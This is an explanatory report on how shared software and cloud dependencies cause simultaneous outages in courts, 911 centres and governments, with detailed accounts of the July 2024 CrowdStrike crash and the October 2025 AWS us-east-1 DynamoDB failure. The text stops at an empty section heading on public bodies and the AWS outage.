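# Cloud and Software Outages as Common-Mode Failures in Public Institutions

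## How one fault can stop several public institutions

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's hosted email and office software failed for customers around the world. The city government of Austin, Texas, warned of email problems, Maine's courts warned that emailed requests for protection orders might not have reached them, and staff in the US Congress lost access to Outlook (Lotz 2026, *Microsoft outage hits courts, Congress*).

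These bodies have different budgets, staff and legal powers, and none runs another's computers, but they failed together because they had bought the same service. Reliability engineers have long studied such failures, above all in nuclear power plants, where a single fault may disable several pumps kept ready for the same job. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling them to the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975. Courts, police forces, hospitals, legislatures and ministries now have the same problem, since many of them depend on the same security software, cloud data centres and office services.

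### Common causes, common modes, cascades and coincidences

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several systems fail. The 2015 entry *common cause failures* in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's dictionary, restricts the term to items that would otherwise be considered independent. It adds that such failures make redundancy, or keeping spare systems for the same job, less effective. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly gave an example in 2001, reproduced in a Penn State World Campus course on health care infrastructure: a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge. Neither affects the other, but damage to the bridge can cut both.

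On 17 April 2024, workers installing a light pole in Kansas City, Missouri, cut a fibre line of the telecoms company Lumen, and calls to the American emergency number, 911, failed in Nebraska, Nevada and South Dakota, Newsday (2024) reported. Kansas City itself had no reported 911 outage. Callers in one Nebraska county got a busy signal. In Las Vegas, calls from landlines failed, but operators could see the numbers of mobile callers and ring them back. In most of South Dakota, people could still text 911.

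A common-mode failure occurs when one fault makes several systems fail in the same way. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike locked users out of Windows computers, which showed the same error screen. CRS's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, lists hospitals and 911 centres among the services disrupted. A spare computer running the same software is not a reliable backup in such a failure, because the same fault can disable it too, and all the affected institutions need the same repair at the same time.

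The meaning of "common mode" varies. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) uses the sense just given, which comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Electropedia's *common mode failures* (2024), the items need only fail in the same way, and the causes can differ. A petroleum-industry standard quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* describes the term as imprecise. The IAEA sense is more useful for public institutions because it excludes cases with no common problem to solve, such as two ministries' printers jamming in the same way for unrelated reasons.

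In a cascading failure, one system's breakdown overloads or disables the next. *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, by Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, distinguishes this from a common-cause failure by how the event starts. The cause of a common-cause failure affects all the components directly, while a cascade starts in one component and the others fail in sequence.

In May 2021, a ransomware attack on four hospitals in San Diego County also disrupted hospitals nearby. Ransomware is malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays, and the attack cut the four hospitals off from their electronic records and imaging systems. They accounted for about a quarter of the region's acute inpatient discharges. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two emergency departments of a neighbouring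 hospital group that the ransomware never infected. Compared with the four weeks before the attack, ambulance arrivals there rose by 35 per cent, the median wait for a treatment room from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen from 158 to 360.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the attack caused all of this, and daily visits were still about 10 per cent above their starting level in the four weeks after the attacked hospitals had recovered. Ambulance arrivals, though, fell most of the way back, as expected if crews had been avoiding those hospitals. *Failure dependence and cascading failures*, by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, distinguishes the cascade, which is an event, from the dependence behind it, which may exist without ever producing one. Neighbouring hospitals depend on one another in this way every day.

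Failures that happen at the same time can have unrelated causes. On the evening of the Kansas City cut, some people in Del Rio, Texas, also could not reach 911, but the cause was a problem with a mobile phone carrier. Lumen does not provide 911 service in Texas. To someone counting affected states that night, Texas would have looked like the fourth state affected by the same fault. Investigators can distinguish a common-cause failure from a coincidence only if they have a record of what caused each outage.

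### The layers that institutions share

When a court clerk opens a case file, asks an AI assistant to summarise it and emails the summary to a judge, the work passes through several layers of technology. At each layer, the court may have a shared dependency, which is a product, service or facility that several institutions need, whether or not they know it.

The court owns the clerk's computer, but the makers of its operating system and security software can change it overnight by sending an update. CRS notes that suppliers have built the delivery channel into the product, which makes updating easier but also spreads the harm faster when an update is bad. According to the same briefing, Windows has over 70 per cent of the market for desktop operating systems, and CrowdStrike has nearly a fifth of the market for security software on such machines. At those shares, two institutions that choose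 independently will often choose the same products.

The case file may sit in a data centre that belongs to a cloud company. A cloud region is a cluster of data centres in one area, and an availability zone is a part of the region built to fail separately. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, states in its guide to fault isolation that each of its regions has at least three zones (AWS, 2024). The zones have independent power and lie up to about 100 kilometres apart, and AWS installs updates in them at different times. A flood or a broken generator should therefore stop one zone at most. Customers can protect themselves against the loss of a zone by spreading work across several zones, and spreading it across regions gives more protection. AWS describes its regions as independent "with a few exceptions".

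Those exceptions involve the control plane, the systems that start, configure and direct cloud services. The systems that do the customers' work are called the data plane. Control planes are more complicated and, according to AWS, statistically more likely to fail. AWS therefore designs its data planes to work without them, so that a server already running keeps running. But starting a replacement server requires the control plane, so failover, which moves work from a failed system to a working one, can depend on the part that has broken. AWS advises customers to have the spare capacity running beforehand.

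BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape*, drawing on AWS's guidance, reports that the control planes for several services, including identity and access, account management and the public directory of web addresses, sit in a single region, often us-east-1 in northern Virginia. A ministry that rents servers only in Europe could therefore still depend on systems in Virginia to point its web address at a spare site.

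The clerk's email to the judge travels through a hosted office service, which keeps mail, calendars and shared documents on the supplier's computers. Staff usually log in to it through an identity service, which checks users' identities for many other programs too. If the identity service stops, staff cannot log in to programs that otherwise work. The harm from an outage at this layer depends on what other systems the institution has. During the Microsoft outage of November 2026, the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom received no email, but its online portal and contact forms kept working, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026).

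The newest layer is AI inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests, usually on the supplier's or a cloud company's computers. The model provider supplies the model and the cloud host owns the machines, though one company may do both. The clerk's AI assistant may therefore make the court depend on two more companies that other courts and the ministry across the street also rely on. It may also make the court depend on other, less visible companies. Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, announced that the November 2026 outage at Microsoft had affected some services involving Claude, as ABC News also reported.

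An institution is likely to depend on more than its direct suppliers. The Nebraska sheriff's office that lost 911 in April 2024 had no reason to know that a light pole in Missouri could affect its service. Kyle Kramer, the technical manager of the 911 centre for Omaha's county, told reporters that large networks usually have "some aggregation point", where traffic from many places comes together. Duplicate lines are common in the industry, and an analyst quoted in Newsday was surprised that they had not prevented the outage.

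### Why separate organisations do not imply separate failures

Organisational separation protects against some causes of failure. A burst pipe in a courthouse stops the court but doesn't affect the police. If all failures were independent in this way, the chance of several institutions failing at once would be the product of their individual chances, which shrinks quickly as the number of institutions grows. That calculation doesn't hold when institutions share a cause of failure, because one fault can stop several of them.

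The simplest way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model, which engineers developed for redundant equipment. Let p be the chance that any one body is down at a given moment, and let β be the share of that chance due to a common cause that stops all of them. Each body then has a chance βp of being down for the shared reason and (1 − β)p of being down for a reason of its own. All n bodies are down if the shared cause strikes or if all n private causes happen to coincide:

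P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If five bodies each have p = 0.001, they are each down for about nine hours a year. With no common cause, the chance that all five are down together is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, which is equivalent to about seven minutes since the Big Bang. With β = 0.1, the chance is about 10⁻⁴, almost all of it from the first term.

| β, the share of downtime with a common cause | Chance that all five are down | Time per year |
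|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 30 billionths of a second |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | about half a minute |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | about 5 minutes |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | about 53 minutes |

Even if only a thousandth of each institution's downtime has a common cause, joint failure is a billion times more likely than if failures were independent. Adding institutions barely lowers the probability of joint failure. The second term shrinks with each one added, but the first does not depend on n, so fifty institutions with the same shared dependency have the same minimum probability of joint failure, 10⁻⁴, as five.

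The result depends on β, which engineers can estimate for a pair of systems by counting the occasions on which one failed alone (n₁) and on which both failed together (n₂). The estimate is β = 2n₂/(n₁ + 2n₂). Eighteen solo failures and one joint failure give 0.1. A second joint failure would raise the estimate to 0.18, so such estimates are fragile when joint failures are rare. The 0.1 in the example is an assumption, which Xie and colleagues also make in their case studies, and not a measurement of courts or hospitals.

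Counting past breakdowns is not enough to assess software, because an update can introduce a new defect. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the beta factor method to software in digital control systems. They look for a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" that connects it to several components. For public institutions, an automatic update or a common login service would be a coupling mechanism.

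The model also assumes that a shared fault stops every body, but real outages seldom do. CRS observed that the July 2024 disruption was sporadic even within single industries. Suppose each shared fault has an even chance of stopping any given body, and such faults happen often enough that each body's total downtime stays the same. The chance that all five are down then drops from 10⁻⁴ to about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is still about six billion times what it would be if failures were independent.

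The formula leaves out cascades, so here it underestimates the chance of joint failure. It treats p as fixed, but in San Diego one group's failure increased the strain on its neighbours. If one body's failure had a one-in-ten chance of bringing down a particular neighbour, the probability of both failing in this way would be about 10⁻⁴, as much as the shared cause contributes in the example.

### Why simultaneity matters for public bodies

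Each of the five bodies in the example is down for about nine hours a year, whatever the value of β. An administrator therefore can't tell a β of zero from a β of 0.1 without looking at the records of all five together. The difference matters a lot for public bodies because they take over one another's work and check one another.

Ambulances in San Diego could be diverted to neighbouring hospitals because those hospitals did not run on the failed system. If they had, patients would have been moved from one emergency department without records to another. The same applies to backups within a single institution. During the outage of November 2026, police forces in Britain asked the public to telephone instead of using online forms, which works only if the telephones do not need the failed service. Lotz reported that the outage disrupted phone systems as well as email in some American cities.

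Oversight requires both the body under scrutiny and the bodies scrutinising it to be able to work. Holt (2026), in *Microsoft services are returning after an outage took down Outlook*, lists the House of Representatives among the organisations affected in November 2026. The outage also affected a lawsuit in which Joyce Beatty, a member of the House, is challenging President Trump's takeover of the Kennedy Center, a performing arts centre in Washington. The government's lawyers asked the court for more time because they could not complete "the necessary coordination", and Beatty's team acknowledged that the outage had affected them too. A legislator, the executive's lawyers and several courts elsewhere all had trouble with the same supplier in the same week.

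The harm in that case was probably slight, since a judge can extend a deadline. Shay Cleary of the National Center for State Courts told Lotz that courts typically have manual procedures to fall back on. Those procedures are less useful to someone in Maine who has emailed a request for a protection order, because the court cannot process a request it never received, and the sender may not know that it didn't arrive.

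## The CrowdStrike update failure of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small data file to Windows computers running its security software. Computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to CRS. CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, so the crashes affected airlines, banks, hospitals and public bodies.

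### How the file crashed the computers

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which has complete control of the machine. Security companies want this access, Geller (2026) reports in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, because software in the kernel can examine a new process and stop it before it does anything, whereas an ordinary program detects the process only after it has started. Kernel software is also harder for malware to tamper with. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the sensor loads early in the start-up sequence so that it can catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do. However, a failure in the kernel can stop the whole computer, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that fails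 and keep running.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updates its sensor. It releases new versions of the sensor, which contain code, and between versions it sends out "Rapid Response Content", data files with patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. The file sent out on 19 July was Rapid Response Content.

The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor. This version could detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism for passing data between programs. The patterns for these attacks arrived in a file numbered 291. CrowdStrike's engineers had defined each pattern with 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

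For months the mismatch did no harm because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, and one of them had a specific criterion in that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of named-pipe activity, the sensor tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20. It read whatever came next in memory and treated it as the address of some text. The address was invalid, and because the read took place in the kernel, Windows stopped with an error screen. A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

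CrowdStrike had tested the patterns, but its tests shared a gap. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and a stress test in March used a pattern that matched any value. Another test with a wildcard in that field would not have exposed the fault. The Content Validator, a program that checks new files before release, compared the patterns with the faulty definition and passed them. Microsoft's certification process tests each sensor version with the files that exist at the time, so it could not cover a file written afterwards. Four earlier patterns, released in March and April, had worked, which gave CrowdStrike more confidence in the new ones.

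CrowdStrike released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to Rapid Response Content such as this file, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data. A court that stayed two versions behind still received the file if its sensor was version 7.11 or later. CrowdStrike designed Rapid Response Content for speed, but this update was meant to gather data on possible new techniques and was not an emergency measure against a known attack.

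### Why withdrawing the file did not end the outage

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. That protected computers that had been switched off or offline, but the defective file was already on the disks of those that had crashed. To replace it, a computer had to start up, connect to the network and download the corrected version before the sensor crashed it again.

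Some computers managed to fetch the corrected file in time. Concord Monitor's *In New Hampshire, global IT problem affects flights, hospitals, courts* (2024) mentions a remedy of turning machines off and on as many as 15 times, which gave them more chances to do so. For machines that could not stay online long enough, CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) set out a manual workaround that required someone to delete the bad file on each one.

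Four days after the crash, CRS wrote that most customers had been able to recover by restarting. In California, however, more than half of the computers at Alameda County's court would not start, and Santa Clara County's court sent technicians to each of its courthouses, according to the Daily Journal's *California courts significantly impacted by global IT outage* (2024).

When staff repair computers by hand, the length of the outage depends on how many technicians an institution has. If N machines need t hours each and w technicians share the work, the job takes about Nt/w hours. Route Fifty's *What states learned from the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that Oklahoma's state government repaired 10,000 devices by the end of the week. At an assumed 15 minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of work, or a full working week for about 60 people. Oklahoma restored its 819 servers within 24 hours.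 It makes sense to start with servers because there are fewer of them and many people depend on each. Iowa's recovery was harder because the state had just changed its networks as part of merging 37 cabinet agencies into 16.

CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again. The Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage* gives one estimate of the worldwide cost of repairs, $700 million, based on an average of $82.50 per machine. Geller reported that losses at the 500 largest American companies alone exceeded $5 billion.

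### Lost emergency calls and lost dispatch software

On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike's website listed 41 American states as customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024). A company spokesperson later told Route Fifty that the number was 43. These figures measure exposure rather than damage, because a state counts as a customer even if only some of its agencies use Falcon.

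News reports often used "911 outages" to describe two different problems with emergency services. In some places people could not get through to an operator, while in others they could, but the operator had lost the software that records calls and sends out crews. *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) gives examples of both.

| Place | Could callers reach a 911 operator? | What staff did |
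|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | Yes | Recorded callers' details by hand |
| Portland, Oregon | Yes | Handled calls without the dispatch software |
| New Hampshire | No, for up to two and a half hours | Rang callers back, then moved to a backup system |
| Alaska | Not reliably | Published other numbers to call |
| Middletown, Ohio | No | Published other numbers to call |

Losing dispatch software slows the response, but staff can use paper for a time. Losing a call is more dangerous because nobody may know that the caller needs help. *New Hampshire 911 Determines Cause of Outage* (2024), from the New Hampshire Division of Emergency Services and Communications, reports that operators could see calls arriving from just after 1 a.m. but could not answer them. They returned the calls quickly, and by 3:30 a.m. the backup system was receiving calls normally. In *Upper Valley health care providers,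 businesses disrupted by tech outages*, Valley News reported that a regional dispatch centre knew of no missed calls. The centre's communications coordinator said the failure had come at probably the best possible time of day, when few people call.

Telephone networks kept working throughout, so operators could ring people back and police could publish alternative numbers. Outside call centres, police officers in Columbus, Ohio, could not look up licence plates from their cars, and firefighters there could not receive dispatch information in their vehicles. In Ocean City, Maryland, the outage reportedly affected alarms that contact the fire department automatically.

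### Courts, ministries and a misleading coincidence

The clearest case of courts closing was in Maryland, where the judiciary announced that every court in the state would close to the public on Friday 19 July, except for emergency matters (*Maryland courts closing to public due to worldwide Microsoft outage*, 2024). It restored all its major systems by Sunday and reopened the courts on Monday (*Maryland courts reopen to public after Microsoft outage*, 2024).

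Most other affected courts stayed open. In New Hampshire, the fault hit about 20 per cent of both the court system's computers and its servers, a spokesperson told the Concord Monitor. It disrupted work ranging from scheduling hearings to monitoring search warrants. By early afternoon, all the servers and two-thirds of the affected computers were running again. Alameda County lost access to both of its case management systems and repaired the one for criminal cases first. Its spokesperson described the effect on the public as "basically minor delays". San Francisco's court reported no disruption.

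The outage also affected the federal government. El-Bawab, Margolin and Haworth (2024) reported in *CrowdStrike outage sparks global chaos with airline, bank and other disruptions* that the Justice Department's technology office called the issue "significant" and could not tell staff when service would be restored. A source told them there was no sign of an effect on law enforcement in the field. The outage also affected the health secretary's operations centre. Some Department of Homeland Security staff could not log in to their desktop computers but could work through phones and web applications, according to the Congressional Research Service.

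El-Bawab and colleagues and the Daily Journal both included the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, in their accounts of the outage, but its network problems had a different cause. Its buildings were open that Friday, but it postponed remote hearings because of those problems. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County (2024) announced the same day that ransomware had struck in the early morning, and that it believed the attack was unrelated to CrowdStrike. The court had switched off its network to contain the damage. It then closed all 36 courthouses on Monday 22 July and reopened them on Tuesday, as Fortune's *36 courthouses of the largest trial court in the U.S. closed* (2024) recounts. The closure fell on the day Maryland's courts reopened after the CrowdStrike failure.

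Like the Texas 911 problem in April 2024, the Los Angeles failure was a coincidence, and counting it with the others would inflate any estimate of β for courts. Another unrelated failure, in Microsoft's Azure cloud on 18 July, cut off customers in its Central United States region for about half a day. The Maryland courts called the events of 19 July a "Microsoft outage", which makes them harder to distinguish from the Azure failure.

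### Why different institutions failed in the same way

The computer crashes were a common-mode failure because the same file reached all the affected machines within 78 minutes and crashed them in the same way. CrowdStrike sent the file directly to each machine, whereas a computer worm spreads from one machine to the next. An institution's firewalls and its separation from other networks therefore offered no protection.

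Across institutions, the outage was a common-cause failure whose effects depended on which machines had crashed and what staff could do without them. Maryland's courts closed, while Alameda's went ahead with scheduled hearings. Phoenix answered calls, but Middletown could not receive them.

A computer's exposure to the failure depended on whether it ran Windows and a recent version of Falcon, and whether it was online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. Having different cloud suppliers did not help, because the fault was in software on the customer's own Windows machines, wherever those machines were. The Center for Internet Security, which supports American state and local governments, sent its members recovery tools for Windows systems in Azure, AWS and Google Cloud. A larger budget did not help either, because the software that failed was extra protection that CrowdStrike's customers had paid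 for.

That last condition probably spared many office computers in the United States, where it was night. Servers normally run all night, so a mix of operating systems or security products more likely explains why only a fifth of the New Hampshire courts' servers failed. If so, much of the courts' resilience came from variety that they may not have planned.

Everyone affected had the same problem, so one set of instructions could serve them all. On 19 July, nearly 4,000 people, including technology leaders from state and local governments, joined an emergency call in which CrowdStrike's chief technology officer explained what had happened. But each institution still had to find its own technicians, and it could hardly borrow them from neighbours whose computers were also down.

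### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the immediate fault within weeks. It made the sensor supply all 21 values and required tests to use a non-wildcard value in every field. It also began testing each new pattern in the sensor's interpreter before release, rather than relying on the validator.

The more important change for public institutions was staged release. CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to a small "canary" group first and then to successively larger groups, called rings. It waits and checks data from the machines that already have the update before moving to the next ring. If they crash, it withdraws the file. If the first ring had contained 1 per cent of the machines that crashed in July 2024, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

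The effect of a bad update also depends on which machines are in the first ring. The update will stop whole institutions if the ring contains all their machines, but will only be a nuisance if it contains a few machines from each of many institutions. CrowdStrike's customers can now choose when and where to install new patterns, so a 911 centre could put its main system and its backup in different rings. This strategy requires some customers to have computers in the early rings. If every customer chose to go last, a defect would reach them all at once again.

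### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft made three main changes to reduce the damage from other companies' programming errors, which it could not prevent. The changes were part of the Windows Resiliency Initiative, which it announced four months after the crash.

Microsoft requires security companies in its Microsoft Virus Initiative to release updates gradually, in rings, and to monitor the results, SecurityWeek reported in June 2025. A company that falls short of the resilience requirements loses its access as a partner, a Microsoft vice-president told CRN in *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. These requirements matter because CrowdStrike's own reforms do not bind its competitors, any of which could make the same mistake.

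Another change was Quick Machine Recovery, a feature that lets administrators remotely fix computers that cannot start, instead of repairing each one by hand. Microsoft planned to give it to testers in early 2025. With this feature, the number of technicians in the formula above matters far less, because one person can repair many machines at once.

The most ambitious change was to move security software out of the kernel, so that a crash would stop only the security program. Some security companies had reservations. At a summit Microsoft held in September 2024, ESET supported greater stability but insisted that kernel access remain an option, according to Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected partners a private preview of the new platform the following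 month.

In March 2026, Geller found the project still at an early stage, with about a dozen of the partnership's roughly 100 companies working closely on it. The work is difficult because security software outside the kernel can monitor less of the system, reacts later and has no more power than the malware it is meant to stop. It also runs more slowly, and an ESET executive worried that customers would respond by turning protections off. He expected some functions to move out of the kernel and others to stay.

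On 17 November 2026, Microsoft made the platform generally available on Windows 11. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes it as "reducing reliance on kernel-mode components", a more modest aim than removing them. Six days later, *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) described the move as having just begun. More than two years after the outage, staged release was established practice at CrowdStrike and a requirement for Microsoft's partners, but many institutions probably still had security software that could crash their computers.

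### Patching quickly and testing first

Staged release has a cost. Machines in the later rings go without the update while they wait, and an attacker may use the time. Let q be the chance that an update is defective, L the loss if a defective update reaches everyone at once, d the delay in days and a the expected daily loss from attacks if nobody has the update. If the first ring reliably reveals defects, and losses grow in proportion to the number of machines, staging is worthwhile when

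qL > ad

If one update in 10,000 is as harmful as the one of July 2024, and L is $5 billion, then qL is $500,000, and a two-hour delay is worthwhile unless attacks during it are expected to cost more than that. The July 2024 file was a strong candidate for staging because it addressed no known emergency. CrowdStrike withdrew it after only 78 minutes, so a pause of a few hours would have been enough to reveal the defect. The assumption of proportional losses also understates the case for staging updates to public bodies, since they rely on one another as backups.

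The calculation is harder when attackers already know about the flaw that an update repairs. *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave this as a reason to expect further outages. He argued that AI had made it much easier for both attackers and defenders to find flaws in code. Organisations were therefore installing fixes faster than ever and had less time to test them, which was especially risky on old systems. In the formula, a and q were both rising. Smith had an interest in this explanation because Microsoft's own services had failed earlier that month, but the mechanism is plausible. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning about hurried fixes from former security officials.

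Congress heard testimony about technology outages on 18 November 2026, after Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, banks and the National Security Agency all had failures within a week. In testimony quoted in *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come* (Backus, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated attack. He also warned that advances in computing were making old systems obsolete faster. The day before the hearing, the former Pentagon official Brett Goldstein had argued in a newspaper article that an adversary would try to do on purpose what a contractor had done by accident.

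It is unclear how far hurried security fixes caused these outages. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that finding flaws had become dramatically faster while correcting them had not (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). His colleague Vasant Dhar objected that nobody had fully explained anything. The known causes partly support Dhar. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug" and Apple blamed an internal update, neither of which is necessarily a security fix. The FAA grounded flights after workers at a site in Arkansas replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable, and the new connection flooded an older system with data. Waiting a few hours between rings will catch an update that crashes computers at once, but it may miss a fault like the FAA's if the old system becomes overloaded only after most of the traffic has moved.

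## Outages of shared cloud regions from October 2025 to October 2026

Institutions could repair their own computers after the CrowdStrike file crashed them, though slowly. When a cloud region fails, the broken machines belong to the supplier, and customers can only wait or move their work elsewhere. At 06:48 UTC on 20 October 2025 (2:48 a.m. in Virginia), customers and many of AWS's own services lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service in the us-east-1 region. AWS restored the connection in under three hours, but disruption in the region lasted more than fourteen hours.

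According to Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office*, us-east-1 is AWS's first and largest region. It has also had most of AWS's worst outages. By July 2026, AWS's list of reports on major incidents had 18 entries going back to 2011, and 11 of them concerned US East or northern Virginia. The region's size explains part of this, because AWS reports only incidents with a broad effect, and a fault in the largest region is more likely to have one.

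### How DynamoDB lost its address

To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Requests to DynamoDB pass through a large and changing set of load balancers, which distribute them among servers, so the service's DNS records need constant updating.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs that manage DynamoDB's DNS records. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and writes plans that specify which of them should receive traffic and in what proportions. The DNS Enactor puts the plans into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently, each in its own availability zone, so updates continue if a zone fails.

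Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks that it is newer than the last one applied. It makes this check once, at the start, and then works through DynamoDB's DNS names one at a time. The job is normally quick, so the check is still valid at the end. On 20 October it was not, and the fault unfolded in five steps:

1. One Enactor ran into unusual delays and had to retry several names.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
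3. That faster Enactor then started a clean-up job, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up job deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every numerical address listed under that name disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to correct the record by hand.

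Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. AWS ran several Enactors to make the service more reliable, but the fault could occur only if one Enactor overtook another. Rechecking the plan's age just before each change, or preventing the deletion of a plan in use, would probably have prevented the outage.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the defect, which suggests that other regions ran the same software. Regions with separate buildings and power supplies can still share a programming error. In this case, the rare timing that exposed the error occurred in only one region.

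### Why a three-hour fault caused a fourteen-hour outage

AWS divides the disruption into three overlapping periods.

| Time on 20 October (UTC) | What customers experienced | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| 06:48–09:40 | Programs could not connect to DynamoDB | The empty DNS record |
| 09:25–17:36 | New servers failed to start, and some had connection problems until 20:50 | Expired leases, then a backlog of network settings |
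| 12:30–21:09 | Some load balancers dropped connections | Health checks that failed on working machines |

EC2, the service through which AWS rents out virtual servers, uses a management program that keeps a lease on each physical machine. The lease is a temporary record that the program controls the machine. The program checks in with each machine every few minutes, and this check requires DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases across the region gradually expired. Existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

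When DynamoDB recovered, the management program tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many that attempts expired before the program could finish them, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Suppose, hypothetically, that the program can complete 1,000 renewals a minute and each must finish within five minutes. It can handle 5,000 attempts arriving together, but if 50,000 arrive and it divides its effort equally, each needs 50 minutes, so they all expire and start again without any renewals being completed.

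AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming requests at 11:14 and began restarting the management machines, which emptied their queues. All leases were restored by 12:28.

New servers could now start, but many could not communicate. The Network Manager, the program that sends each new server its network settings, had hours of delayed changes to work through and did not catch up until 17:36.

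This backlog led to the trouble with the load balancers. A health-check system tests the machines behind them and takes any that fail out of service. It was putting new servers to work before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines repeatedly failed and then passed their checks. The extra work overloaded the health-check system, which set off automatic failover between zones. Failover is meant to protect customers from a broken zone, but here it took more working machines out of service. Engineers ended the connection errors at 16:36 by switching it off.

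The outage began as a common-cause failure, when everything that needed DynamoDB lost it at once, and then became a cascade. Some damage lasted longer than the fourteen hours. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large data sets, had tried to replace some of its servers while EC2 could not start new ones. AWS finished restoring the affected Redshift systems at 11:05 on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the fault began.

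*AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the external internet-monitoring company ThousandEyes, attributes the length of the outage to recovery stages that had to happen in sequence. The company's first report, published during the outage, put the apparent end of the problem at about 09:35 UTC. DynamoDB recovered then, but the load balancers took another eleven and a half hours to return fully to normal. An institution that stopped using its backup arrangements at the first sign of recovery could have needed them again that afternoon.

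### Effects outside Virginia

Some customers had trouble in October 2025 even though their own workloads ran in other regions. Several AWS control planes operate from a single region, often us-east-1, and this dependence affected at least three functions elsewhere.

The first was sign-in. Until 08:25, some customers could not log in to the web console for managing their AWS services, even for regions outside Virginia. This affected people using an account's master login and organisations whose staff logged in through AWS's general sign-in address.

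Redshift had a similar weakness. Because of a programming defect, it used the identity service in Virginia to look up a user's groups, wherever the data were stored. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who relied on that identity service could not run queries. Customers whose user accounts were stored in Redshift itself were not affected by the defect.

AWS's support centre also failed. It moved to another region as designed, but it still relied on a system that held customers' account information. AWS had built the support centre to bypass this system if requests to it failed, but the system returned invalid responses instead. This locked out legitimate customers, many of whom had reason to contact support, and they could not open or update support cases until 09:40.

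These effects ended within three hours, far sooner than those in Virginia. A ministry with all its servers in Europe would probably have kept its services running, and the main danger would have been a second problem that staff needed to log in to fix.

Servers already running in us-east-1 stayed healthy, as AWS intends by separating control planes from data planes. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, though changes took longer to pass to and from us-east-1. Both cases support AWS's advice to have spare capacity running before a failure. But a healthy server could do little for the public if it needed DynamoDB to answer requests or if a load balancer had stopped sending it traffic.

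### Public bodies and the AWS outage

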